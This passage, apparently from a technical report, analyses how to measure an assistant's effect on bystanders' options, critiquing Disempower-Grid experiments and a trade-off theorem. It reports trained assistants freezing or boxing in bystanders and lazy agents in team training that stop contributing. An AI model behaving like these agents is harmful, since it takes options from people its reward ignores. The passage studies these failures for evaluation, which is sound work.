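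If the budget allows, it is worth computing both empowerment and individual power and examining cases where they move in opposite directions. If an assistant raises a person's empowerment while their individual power falls, the person has probably gained control over things that don't matter to any goal on the list, or the controls no longer do what people expect. If individual power rises while empowerment falls, the assistant may have made a few goals more dependable by closing off everything else, and someone should check what the list left out.

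## Estimating how much an agent has taken away

Scoring Ben's options while the cart stands in the doorway gives one number. To find out how much the cart has taken away, an evaluator needs a second number, for what Ben could have done if the cart had behaved differently. The subtraction is easy, but its result depends on several choices, which the evaluator should make before looking at any results. The whole procedure goes like this:

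1. Decide whose options count. Here they are Ben's, and Ana's get a separate calculation.
2. Fix the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the measure looks.
3. Choose a model of how the people act.
4. Choose the reference policy, the behaviour to compare the cart with.
5. Simulate the reference policy and the learned policy many times from the same starting positions, and score Ben's options at every step.
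6. Subtract the learned policy's total from the reference policy's total.

### From a score at each moment to a total

Yang and colleagues use this comparison to define disempowerment for a bystander. Let E(s) be the bystander's effective empowerment in state s, and let s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on be the states that the simulation passes through. Then

J(policy) = the expected value of E(s_0) + γE(s_1) + γ²E(s_2) + …

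D = J(reference policy) − J(learned policy)

A positive D means that the bystander could do less, in total, than under the reference policy. In the paper's experiments, episodes last 50 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the weights add up to about 39.5. If the cart takes 3 bits away from Ben at every step, D is about 118. Dividing by 39.5 gives the average loss of 3 bits per step, which is easier to interpret and to compare between experiments of different lengths.

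A total also doesn't show how a loss is spread over time. If the cart shuts Ben in for the first ten steps, taking 3 bits from him at each step, and then leaves, D is about 29. D is the same if the cart takes 0.73 bits from him at every step of the episode. Ben might find one much worse than the other, so it's worth plotting his score step by step as well as reporting the total.

The horizon limits which losses can be measured. Yang and colleagues use a horizon of three steps. If Ben's bench is five steps from the door, he can reach the same places in three steps whether or not the cart blocks the door, so the measured loss is zero while he stays at the bench. A short horizon works best in small rooms, where people are always close to whatever might get blocked.

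### The reference policy decides the verdict

Ben has 1 bit of options when the cart is in the doorway, 3 bits when it is beside the door, and 4 bits when it is away from the door. The next table lists his loss at a single moment for each cart position, compared with four possible references. Negative numbers are gains.

| Reference | Ben's bits under it | Loss with cart in doorway | Loss with cart beside door | Loss with cart away |
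|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart parks away from the door | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cart parks beside the door | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Cart picks one of the three places at random | 2.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| Cart was already in the doorway and stays there | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

So Ben's measured loss from the blocked doorway is 3 bits, 2 bits or zero, depending on the reference, although he is equally stuck in every case. With the last reference, a cart that has been in his way all week is counted as doing him no harm by staying there, and it gets credit for any other position.

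Yang and colleagues compare the learned assistant with one that picks its actions uniformly at random. Anyone can apply this comparison to any environment without deciding what good behaviour would be. But a random cart also gets in Ben's way, since it spends a third of its time in the doorway. Compared with that, a cart that always parks beside the door counts as increasing Ben's options, even though he would have more if it parked further away.

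A random assistant also does some good by accident. Yang and colleagues examine a case of omission, in which the learned assistant never touches a box that traps the bystander. An assistant that pushes boxes at random will sometimes free him, so D is positive for the learned assistant. D would be zero if the reference were an assistant that does nothing. "Failed to help" seems a better description of this than "took something away", and an evaluator who uses a random reference should report the two separately.

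Yet another possible reference is the most considerate policy that helps the user just as much. In one layout from the earlier version of the work, the assistant pushes a box into the hallway that the bystander needs. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have been equally well off if the assistant had simply moved aside. Measured against moving aside, the entire loss is avoidable, which is probably what Ben would most like to know. The drawback is that someone has to find the considerate policy first, and in a large environment this may be as hard as training the assistant. (Impact penalties need a baseline for the same reason, and raise similar problems.)

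No single reference is right, so it makes sense to report D against at least two. If D changes sign between them, the disagreement is about what Ben was entitled to expect, and more simulation won't settle it.

### What happens when a person follows a fixed route

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the simulated user and bystander are planners that use A*, a standard search algorithm that finds a shortest route to a goal. This creates a problem for the definition as written, because a planner in a given position always makes the same move. Its effective empowerment is therefore about 0 bits, like Ben's when he goes out by the left door every day. J is then about zero under both policies, and so is D, even if the cart has sealed the room.

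The definition can also overestimate a person's control over the outcome. Suppose the cart rolls at random in front of the left or right door, and Ben's planner sends him out by the other one. Anyone who knows which way Ben walked can tell which door he left by, so his actions carry 1 bit of information about the outcome. But the cart's position determined which door he used, and Ben only reacted to it. This error can occur whenever a person's later moves depend on what other agents have just done.

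In practice, Yang and colleagues avoid the first problem by using two models of the same person. One is a planner, which determines where the bystander goes and therefore which states the simulation visits. The other acts at random, and the program uses it to score each of those states. This is reasonable because the score measures what the person could have done instead of following the route. But it means the reported D comes from the estimator's assumptions rather than from the written definition.

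The planners also don't adapt. Real people who find a cart in the doorway every morning might start using another exit or move their bench, but D computed with a fixed planner doesn't account for these changes.

### How the Monte Carlo estimator works

A Monte Carlo estimate is one that comes from running a random simulation many times. To score a state for Ben, the program of Yang and colleagues does the following:

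1. Put everyone where they are in that state.
2. Have Ben take one particular action.
3. Let everyone, including Ben and the assistant, move at random for the rest of the three steps, and record the cell where Ben ends up.
4. Repeat this many times, and then do the same for each of Ben's other actions.
5. Count how often each end cell c followed each first action a, and turn the counts into probabilities p(c | a). Averaging these over the actions gives p(c), the overall probability of each cell.

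The score is the average, over the first actions, of this sum:

the sum over end cells c of p(c | a) × log( p(c | a) / p(c) )

If every first action leads to the same spread of end cells, each ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and Ben has no measured influence. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, each unit would be about 1.44 bits, which would change the size of D but not its sign.

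The estimator departs from the definition in step 2. The definition concerns whole sequences of actions, while the program varies only the first action and treats Ben's own later moves as noise. To show how much this matters, the table compares the two calculations over three steps in a simple case where Ben is alone, moves left or right at each step, and stays put if he hits a wall.

| Where Ben is | Information from all three actions (bits) | Information from the first action only (bits) |
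|---|---|---|
| In a long corridor | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| Shut into two adjacent squares | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Between two closets that lock behind him | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Ben is shut into two squares, he loses 0.81 bits by the definition but only 0.31 by the estimator. His last move alone determines where he ends up, so an observer learns nothing about that from his first move. The estimator is further off when the cart's actions replace the corridor with a choice between two closets. Ben then loses 0.81 bits by the definition but gains 0.69 by the estimator. Because the estimator varies only the first action, it favours situations in which one early move determines the outcome, including traps.

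Lengthening the horizon doesn't help, because random later moves gradually obscure the effect of the first action. In the long corridor, that action carries 1 bit after one step, 0.5 after two, 0.31 after three and about 0.08 after ten. An evaluator who wants to look further ahead has to sample whole action sequences, and with five actions there are 125 three-step sequences and nearly 10 million ten-step sequences.

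The other departure is in step 3, where the assistant moves at random instead of following the policy under test. Suppose two carts wait beside the door. One stays put when Ben approaches, while the other always rolls in front of him. As long as both are beside the door, Ben gets the same score with either, because the program replaces both with the same random cart. D includes the second cart's restriction only if Ben walks towards the door during the episode and the cart blocks it, so D leaves the restriction out if his planned route never goes that way. D can also count a restriction that doesn't exist, since Ben gets the same score with a cart that waits in the doorway but moves when asked as with one that waits there and refuses to move.

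The estimate therefore describes the states that an assistant leads to, but not how the assistant would respond to Ben in those states. This may be a small error in a gridworld where the assistant restricts people by moving boxes, because boxes stay where someone has pushed them. But a scheduling program that rebooks a room whenever someone cancels restricts people mostly through its responses. The obvious fix is to let the assistant follow its own policy while Ben tries different actions, which requires running that policy in every simulated continuation.

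### Sampling error

Even a correct procedure gives a wrong number when it uses too few simulated runs, and the error has a direction. Suppose Ben has 5 actions and can end up in any of 10 cells, and nothing he does makes any difference. With 100 runs per action, chance alone ensures that the counts after "left" differ a little from the counts after "right". The formula treats these differences as influence. A standard large-sample approximation for the excess is

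(number of actions − 1) × (number of end cells − 1) / (2 × total runs × ln 2)

which here is 4 × 9 / (2 × 500 × 0.693), or roughly 0.05 bits. That's small beside the loss of a whole bit, but it is a sixth of the 0.31 bits that the estimator gives Ben for an open corridor.

Neuroscientists have studied this bias closely because they can't always record more data. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated a pair of neurons whose responses did not depend on which of two stimuli was present. The uncorrected estimates of the neurons' information about the stimulus were still above zero, and were higher with 100 samples than with 1,000. In their other simulations, the excess grew with the number of possible responses and was larger when the true information was low. Averaging over many repetitions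 makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce the bias.

The bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts one J from the other if Ben can reach equally many cells under both policies. If he can reach 10 cells under the reference and only 2 under the learned policy, the approximation is too high by about 0.052 bits for the first and 0.006 for the second. D then overstates the loss by about 0.046 bits per step, or 1.8 over a 50-step episode. The bias therefore tends to exaggerate real restrictions, at least when they reduce the number of cells Ben can reach.

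*Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of brain recordings, uses a simple correction. The researchers shuffled the order of the stimuli 100 times, which removed any real link to the responses, and recalculated the information each time. They then subtracted this surrogate estimate from the original one. For Ben, the evaluator would shuffle the labels that record each run's first action. The correction works best when the true information is low, and slightly underestimates it when it is high.

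*A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) presents software with several bias corrections and notes that how well each one works depends on the statistics of the data. An evaluator with a fast simulator can avoid much of the bias by running it more often. Ten times as many runs cut the bias to about a tenth, or roughly 0.005 bits in the example with 10 end cells.

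### When noise becomes a high rate

Researchers often summarize results from many layouts by the share in which the bystander lost options. If every positive D counts as a loss, noise alone can make that share high. For example, if an assistant has no effect on anyone and the estimates are unbiased, noise will still make D positive in about half the layouts, and researchers would report that the assistant disempowers bystanders 50 per cent of the time.

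The earlier version of the work by Yang and colleagues used a slightly stricter rule. It classed a layout as disempowering if the user's average empowerment rose between the first five and the last five rounds of training while the bystander's fell. If both changes were independent noise, a quarter of layouts would meet this rule. They also trained an assistant to increase both people's empowerment, and by the same rule it still disempowered the bystander in about half of 106 layouts. But in those layouts, the bystander's empowerment was on average only 0.59 per cent lower than with a random assistant, and the difference was not statistically significant, so many of these apparent losses may be noise.

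The later version also reports rates, but doesn't state a minimum size for D or a statistical test for each layout. The rates are still informative when the results go in the same direction in nearly every layout, because noise is a poor explanation for that. Middling rates are hard to interpret, because a rate of 50 per cent could mean a serious restriction in half the layouts or no effect in any of them.

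As a quick check, the evaluator can compare the reference policy with itself, using two independent sets of runs, and count how often D is positive. The learned policy's rate should be well above this baseline. It also helps to choose a minimum loss in advance, say 0.1 bits per step, and to train the assistant several times from different random starts, since a single training run might have produced an unusually obstructive policy.

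### Text, websites and logs

Counting end cells doesn't work when states are web pages or conversations, because nearly every one is unique. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a program that counts strings would record two outcomes.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) avoids this with a method called EELMA, which needs only logs of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed later. A language model first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that paraphrases get similar numbers. Two scoring functions are then trained to distinguish the actual later observation from decoys taken from other logs. One uses only the current observation, and the other also uses the agent's action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action helps to identify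 the later observation, which is effective empowerment.

They tested EELMA on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where direct counting gives the right answer. EELMA's ranking of states correlated with the true ranking at 0.80 to 0.94. When they paraphrased the descriptions, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13.

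The method then gave sensible but imprecise results on websites. In one experiment, an agent had to find a hidden user name and password and log in to a shop's administration page. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. Information can't be negative, so the second number is partly an artefact of the approximation. Retraining the estimator can also change the results. For one model on a shopping site, three training runs on the same logs gave 0.481, 0.578 and 0.600 bits.

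Varied but useless behaviour can also score highly. A version of the Qwen model did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit but scored fairly high because it went to outside websites in 40 per cent of its attempts. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones because they invented many invalid commands and got many different error messages back.

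All of this measures the agent's own power. To measure an assistant's effect on the power of a user or bystander, an evaluator would need that person's observations, actions and later outcomes. Logs from a deployed assistant supply only one of the two terms in the subtraction, so the evaluator would need a second set collected under the reference policy, for instance by randomly assigning people to one version or the other. The logs must also include different actions by people in similar situations, or the planner problem recurs. A confused person who triggers a different error message every time would look influential, just as the small models did.

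The score also depends on the person's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, a language model's effective empowerment in the gridworld fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the grid was the same and nobody had blocked anything. If the people in one group are more tired or less experienced than those in the other, their score will be lower for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

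### Counting the skills that a person could use

Other researchers try to estimate the maximum instead. Ji and colleagues call it "potential empowerment" and define it over sets of skills, where a skill is a policy with a label, such as "go to the far corner". If an observer can always tell from the outcome which of 16 equally likely skills the agent used, the agent's potential empowerment is at least 4 bits.

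*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) turns this into a training method. One policy learns skills that a classifier can tell apart by their results, and a second learns to reach places where many such skills are available. In a simplified game similar to Minecraft, the agent gathered materials and made tools without being rewarded for it, and completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt.

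The method requires from 100 million simulation steps, for a robot gripper with three blocks, to 2 billion, for the game. Researchers must also decide which variables count. In a world with a four-legged robot and a ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena when all 42 variables counted, and to the ball when only the ball's position did. In the game, the researchers left out health and hunger so that the agent wouldn't get credit for being able to starve itself. Where positions are continuous, tiny distinguishable movements can push the estimate up without limit, so the researchers added random noise to the positions that the classifier receives, which stops differences smaller than the noise from counting.

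Applied to Ben, the recipe would train a simulated Ben's skills while the cart follows its learned policy, then train them again while it follows the reference policy. This would correct one flaw of the Monte Carlo estimator, because the cart would respond to Ben as it really does. But a simulated Ben with 100 million steps of practice could do things the real Ben can't, and would find ways around the cart that no one in the workshop would think of. The version of the recipe that worked best in the game also starts several skills from exact copies of one state, which is possible only in a simulator.

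Subtracting these estimates is also unreliable, because each is at best a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true difference. If Ben truly has 4 bits under the reference and 3 with the learned policy, but training finds only 2.5 and 2.8 bits' worth of skills respectively, the cart appears to have given him 0.3 bits when it took away 1. An evaluator would have to show that the skill learning works about equally well in both conditions, for example by testing it first on small layouts where exact calculation is still possible.

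## Why an assistant to one person can restrict another

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, to find out how often an assistant trained to help one person leaves another with fewer options. Their first results, published in November 2025, came from grids they had drawn by hand. A later revision added 400 layouts generated by a program. Bystanders lost options in both kinds of layout, but far less often in the generated ones.

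### The grid and the people in it

Each world is a grid of cells with some walls, some boxes, a user and a bystander. Each person has their own goal cell. When they reach it, they score a point and get a new goal on another open cell. A point for one person never takes a point from the other. Both follow the fixed route planner described earlier. Neither can walk through boxes, and only the assistant can move them.

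The assistant's abilities differ across four conditions. In two, it has a body that occupies a cell. It can only push adjacent boxes in one of these, and can also pull them in the other. In another condition, it has no body and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring open cell. In the last, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

Each assistant learns through proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training runs for 250 rounds of 50 steps in 100 copies of the world, a total of 1.25 million steps, and takes about three minutes on one graphics card. The assistant's reward depends only on the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if their options over the episode add up to less than they would with an assistant that acts at random.

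### One hallway, 110 times

The first version used four objectives that don't require the assistant to know what the user wants, including maximising the user's empowerment and maximising the number of states the user can reach. The researchers drew an example grid for each of the four conditions, with the user starting trapped in a corner. The bystander lost options in every grid under every objective, and the losses were statistically significant.

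In the push-and-pull grid, the assistant could pull back the box it pushes into the bystander's hallway, but it never does, because it has no information that anyone wants to come out. An assistant that could only push helped the user less, and the bystander lost about as much as with the assistant that could do both. So limiting an assistant's abilities doesn't necessarily protect bystanders.

In the grid with freezing, the assistant froze the bystander increasingly often during training, although its reward contained only the user's empowerment. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

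The researchers then made 110 variations of the push-and-pull grid by moving the goals and a key that a person had to collect first. The bystander lost options in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box there. Yang and colleagues concluded that the losses come from spaces the assistant can block, rather than from a conflict between what the two people want. That conclusion is reasonable for this grid, but all 110 variations have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they mostly test a single layout. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the grids by hand and that the effect needs a bottleneck.

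An earlier conference abstract by the same group, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), started from a more practical setting, caregiving, where the aim is often to improve someone's general autonomy rather than to help with one task. It pointed out that earlier work on empowerment assumed one helper and one person, while real assistive devices are often used in homes where relatives and caregivers are also present.

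### How often it happened in generated layouts

For the revision, the researchers tested two assistant objectives on 400 generated layouts, each five by five cells. One assistant maximises the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. (According to an appendix, an assistant maximising the user's chance of reaching the goal can see that goal, which would make the inference easy.) The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

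| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With the same pushing and pulling abilities, an empowerment-maximising assistant had a disempowerment rate of 96 per cent in the hallway variations and 56 per cent here. The comparison is rough because the two versions used different criteria for disempowerment, but the hallway probably accounts for much of the difference.

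The gaps between the two objectives in the top two rows, 6 and 5 points, are too small to rely on. Even if each percentage is based on all 400 layouts, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 3.5 points, though a layout-by-layout comparison could be more precise. The gaps in the other two rows, 27 and 69 points, are much too large to be due to chance.

### Freezing, and why more capability did not always mean more loss

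The two assistants in the last row have the same abilities and work in the same layouts. Only their objectives differ, yet the rate is 27 per cent for one and 96 per cent for the other. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that disempowerment depends on the learned policy and is not a fixed property of the environment. They also suggest that with the right objective, a more capable assistant can help its user while doing less harm to the bystander.

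The gap is probably because a bystander affects the two rewards differently. If the assistant's reward depends on the user reaching one particular cell, the bystander matters only when he might get in the way. Freezing him while he is off the user's route keeps the route clear and takes the assistant only one step. If the reward is the user's empowerment, a frozen bystander is also an obstacle that won't move for four steps, which can reduce the number of cells the user can reach. Freezing him also uses a step in which the assistant could have moved a box.

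The assistant that infers the goal probably gains something from freezing the bystander, because indifference alone is unlikely to produce a rate of 96 per cent. The training includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, so an assistant that gained nothing from freezing should freeze the bystander about as often as the random reference does. The empowerment objective isn't safe either. An assistant with that objective learned to freeze the bystander in the hand-drawn grid, and its rate across layouts was still 27 per cent.

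In the empowerment column, the rate rises from 43 to 56 per cent when the assistant can pull as well as push, then falls to 31 per cent when it has no body and can move any box. The rate may fall partly because an assistant without a body can't block anyone's path.

The reference, a random assistant, may be another reason, because it has the same abilities as the learned one. When the learned assistant can freeze the bystander, so can the random one. If one in ten of the random assistant's actions is a freeze, the bystander will be frozen, and have no influence, for about 4 steps in every 14, or 29 per cent of the time. A learned assistant that rarely freezes anyone can leave him better off than the random one does, even if it blocks a door, and the layout would then not count as disempowering. The rates in different rows are therefore hard to compare, and the fall from 31 to 27 per cent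 may only mean that the random assistant does more harm to the bystander.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons within a row, where both assistants have the same reference. It also makes the 96 per cent worse than it looks, because in nearly every layout that assistant left the bystander with fewer options than an assistant that freezes him at random did.

### How much the percentages can support

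The revision sets no minimum loss or significance threshold, so noise alone would give a rate of about 50 per cent. The five rates between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore hard to interpret. The rates of 27 and 31 per cent are well below half, so in most of those layouts the bystander probably had more options than with the random assistant. Only the 96 per cent rate is far above what noise would produce.

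Repeated training runs would provide a check without much computing time. Training five more assistants in each of 100 layouts would take about 25 hours on the researchers' hardware. An evaluator could then count only the layouts in which nearly all the assistants reduced the bystander's options.

The way the program generates layouts also matters, because the user always starts out in need of help while the bystander starts with a clear path. The program places the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes in the adjacent cells. It then finds the bystander's shortest path to the goal, places the remaining boxes away from that path, and rejects the layout if the goal has become unreachable. The assistant can therefore push a box onto the bystander's path, but initially has no box to remove from it.

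This probably makes the rates higher than if both people started out in difficulty, because an assistant clearing a way for the user would then sometimes free the bystander by accident. The small grid probably raises them too, since one misplaced box can close off much of the floor in a world of 25 cells that also holds walls, other boxes and people. The rates therefore apply best to crowded places where one person needs obstacles moved and the other doesn't.

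The simulated people are also unusually helpless, since they can't move a box themselves or ask the assistant to do it. A real person who found a box in the hallway would often push it aside. But the simulated people always keep trying to leave, while some real people would get discouraged and stop. Yang and colleagues say they kept the people's behaviour fixed to show that disempowerment can arise even in a very simple setting, and the experiments do show that. Estimating how common it is among people who adapt would take different experiments.

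There is little direct evidence from outside the grids. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants built for one user that came to involve other people. It identifies 118 instances of risk, 94 of them supported by the studies' own data, and sorts them into mistakes about who is speaking or when to speak, breaches of privacy, poor coordination, failures of authority and social disruption. None of these categories measures a loss of options. The case closest to the overbooked meeting rooms involved scheduling agents that committed to plans before finding out whether everyone affected was available.

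### Four ways the bystander lost options

Yang and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind the losses. In one, the assistant stands on the bystander's goal. This can ruin the bystander's episode, because he can't score and no new goal appears until he does. Yet a measure based on reachable cells barely changes. If he could reach nine cells before and can reach eight now, he has lost 0.17 bits, the same as if the assistant were standing on a cell he had no use for.

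In another case, the assistant moves boxes to help the user and leaves a corridor only one cell wide, where two people can't pass each other. On open floor, a person who can step in four directions or stay put has five possible results from one step, or 2.32 bits. In the corridor he has three, or 1.58 bits, and with the user right behind him he has two, or 1 bit. No single box shuts him in, and he regains the third option when the user moves away, so someone looking at a still picture of the grid could easily miss the restriction.

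The assistant can also leave a bystander trapped. As with the box discussed earlier, whether this counts as taking options away depends on the reference used for comparison. The layout generator rejects any layout where the bystander can't reach his first goal, so he can start out trapped only if that goal is inside the trap with him. This mechanism may therefore account for few of the losses in the table.

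Freezing is the most direct of the four. While it lasts, all the bystander's actions have the same result, so he has 0 bits. It is also the easiest to prevent, because a designer can remove the freeze action. Removing it would not prevent the other three, which need only an assistant that can stand somewhere, move boxes or leave them alone.

### What the trade-off theorem proves

The experiments show that these losses can happen. Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem about when they must happen, and an earlier section gave its condition: the bystander loses when η × δ is larger than ε. How much the theorem explains depends on how it defines a loss. Let V_ref(s) be the total options the bystander can expect from state s onwards under the reference policy. Let Q_learned(s, a) be the total if the assistant takes action a in state s and follows the learned policy afterwards. The loss from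 the action is

loss(s, a) = V_ref(s) − Q_learned(s, a)

The user's gain is the same difference with the sign reversed, calculated from the user's options. A trade-off action gives the user a gain and the bystander a loss of at least δ, and η measures how much more often the learned policy takes such actions than the reference does.

The bystander loses at least δ from each trade-off action, so the total loss from the excess actions is at least η × δ. Let G be the bystander's net gain from all the other differences between the two policies, and assume that G is at most ε. The disempowerment D is this total loss minus G, so it is at least η × δ − ε, which is positive when the condition holds.

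Q_learned already includes everything the assistant does later, so the proof counts the same losses several times. Suppose the reference cart always parks beside Ben's door, leaving him 3 bits, and the learned cart always parks in the doorway, leaving him 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on all the steps add up to 10. Ben's total is 30 under the reference and 10 under the learned policy, so D is 20. But the proof also assigns a loss of 30 − 10 = 20 to each act of parking, because it includes all the parking that follows. The discounted number of visits to the doorway is 10, so η × δ is 200, ten times the real loss.

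Overcounting can even make a net gain look like a loss. Ignore discounting, and suppose the cart's first move gives Ben 5 bits more than the reference for one step. He then gets 1 bit less than the reference at each of the next four steps, so he ends up 1 bit ahead. At those four steps, his remaining losses are 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits. If δ is 2 and all four actions help Ana, the first three count as trade-offs, and η × δ is 6. That is more than the 5 bits he gained, so the condition seems to show that he lost.

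The proof avoids this contradiction only because G covers every other difference between the policies, including differences in which states they visit. In the example, G must be at least 7 bits, although Ben never gained more than 5. This broad definition makes the theorem true, but nobody can tell whether G is small without already knowing D.

An older result, due to Kakade and Langford in 2002, fixes the problem. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) states it for the difference between any two policies. Applied to Ben, it becomes

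D = the expected sum, over steps t, of γ^t × (V_ref(s_t) − Q_ref(s_t, a_t))

The states and actions still come from the learned policy, but under Q_ref, the reference policy takes over after that one action. Each loss is therefore counted once, at the action that causes it. For the cart that always blocks the door, parking causes a loss of 2 bits each time, so 10 discounted visits give a total loss of 20 bits. In the other example, the sum is −5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = −1, which correctly shows a gain.

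*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. By definition, Q_ref(s_t, a_t) is the expected score at step t plus γ times V_ref of the next state. When we add up the terms, every V_ref except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. This leaves the reference policy's total minus the learned policy's total, which is D.

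If Q_ref replaces Q_learned in the definition of a trade-off, η × δ becomes a valid lower bound on the loss from the trade-off actions. Then ε only has to cover the gains from other actions, which an evaluator can estimate by simulation. The evaluator can also use the individual terms of the sum to see which actions caused the loss. This requires a state to have the same score under both policies. The written definition of effective empowerment doesn't guarantee that, but the researchers' program does, because it always scores a state as if everyone moved at random.

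Even the corrected theorem doesn't explain why helping a user should hurt a bystander, because the proof never uses the user's gain. If we removed that gain from the definition of a trade-off action, the bystander would still end up worse off whenever their losses exceeded their gains.

### The bottleneck case

In the appendix, Yang and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause by considering bottlenecks that the assistant can open or close. When a bottleneck is closed, the bystander can reach only some of the states he could reach if it were open, and his total falls by at least δ. If closing it also raises the user's total, they classify the closure as a trade-off action and apply the theorem.

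This step has a gap because closing a bottleneck is judged against keeping it open, while a trade-off is judged against the reference. Parking the cart beside Ben's door instead of further away partly closes a bottleneck, but it still counts as a gain for him if the reference is a cart that parks at random, as in the earlier comparison of references. The argument works only if the reference is at least as good for Ben as keeping the passage open, and a random assistant often isn't.

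The bottleneck case also doesn't cover the box in the hallway, because that case requires the user to gain from closing the passage rather than leaving it open. In the hallway grid, the user would have done just as well if the assistant had moved aside without pushing the box. The assistant had two equally good ways to help the user, and its reward did not favor the one that left the bystander a way out.

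## How team training can leave a partner with little influence

The bystanders in Disempower-Grid lost options because the assistant's reward left them out. Rewarding an agent for what the team achieves together doesn't necessarily protect its partner, who can end up with hardly any effect on the result while the team's score stays the same or even rises.

### The partner that learns to do nothing

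Suppose a skilled agent working alone earns its team 10 points per episode. A partner that has just started to learn gets in the way, and the total drops to 6. With enough practice, the two of them would earn 14. But no training episode has reached 14 yet, and the team has earned 4 more points when the partner stands still. The learning program therefore adjusts the partner's policy towards standing still, so the partner stops practising and the team stays at 10.

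The lost practice may have gained the team far more points than it would have lost. If each episode of practice raises the joint score by 0.08, the score takes 100 episodes to rise from 6 to 14. The team loses 100 points over the first 50 episodes, regains them over the next 50, and gains 4 points per episode after that. A learning rule that responds to recent results will often end the practice well before the fiftieth episode.

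Sunehag, Lever and colleagues called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). In their example, two footballers share a reward equal to the number of goals. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

"Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" reports tests of pairs of agents on seven tasks in small mazes, with ten training runs of 50,000 episodes for each design. In one task, Fetch, the team scores 3 points when an agent picks up an item on the far side of the map and 5 more when the agent brings it back. The best plan is to take turns, with one agent collecting while the other delivers. The paper's method, value decomposition, estimates the team's future reward as the sum of two parts, each calculated from what one agent has seen. Training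 adjusts the sum to fit the team's reward, and each part tends to come to reflect its own agent's contribution without separate training. In Fetch, for example, one agent's part rose shortly before that agent delivered an item.

Value decomposition did much better than either a single learner controlling both agents or two learners that each tried to predict the team's reward independently. But in Fetch with only one corridor, it still produced a lazy agent until both agents shared a neural network, which made anything one learned available to the other. When the researchers also gave each agent a label for its role, the pair learned the task perfectly.

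Sometimes the team does best when one partner has a small role. In another task, Checkers, an apple earns the team 10 points if the first player eats it and 1 point if the second does, while a lemon loses 10 points if the first player eats it and 1 point if the second does. The team scores most when the second player eats the lemons in the way and leaves the apples to the first. In the example with 10 and 14 points, a better algorithm would get the partner to take part again because the team would score more. If a trained partner would only bring the total to 9.9, the team would score more without it, and a better algorithm wouldn't change that. That matters if the partner is a person who wants to take part.

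A lazy agent hasn't necessarily lost options either. It could still walk to the pickup point, but it doesn't. It loses options when the skilled agent has learned habits around an idle partner and no longer accommodates anything the partner might try.

### Lazy agents made from language models

The same thing can happen when agents take turns. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found it in a pair of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems. One agent plans and checks progress, and the other does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions, and only the final answer earns a reward. After training with an existing method called ReMA, the calculating agent often returned blanks or copied what the planner had written.

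To measure each agent's influence, the researchers stopped the model from attending to one agent's turn and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the calculating agent had much less than the planner.

Despite this, the pair's accuracy barely changed. On the 500 problems in MATH500, it fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after, a difference of three problems. That is too small to show that laziness made the answers worse, but it shows how easily one agent can stop contributing without a noticeable change in the score. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent and restored part of the lost influence.

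Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training objective, which divides the learning signal from each attempt by its number of turns. Suppose two successful attempts start the same way, but one finishes after two turns and the other after four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so training pushes the model twice as hard towards the short one. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the objective favoured them. The researchers claim that the bias also favours short attempts when both fail. But their formula implies the opposite, because the larger weight pushes the model harder away from the short failure.

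Removing the division reduced laziness but didn't end it. The full remedy also rewards turns that influence later ones and teaches the calculating agent to discard its earlier mistakes. It reached 78.4 per cent, but that figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

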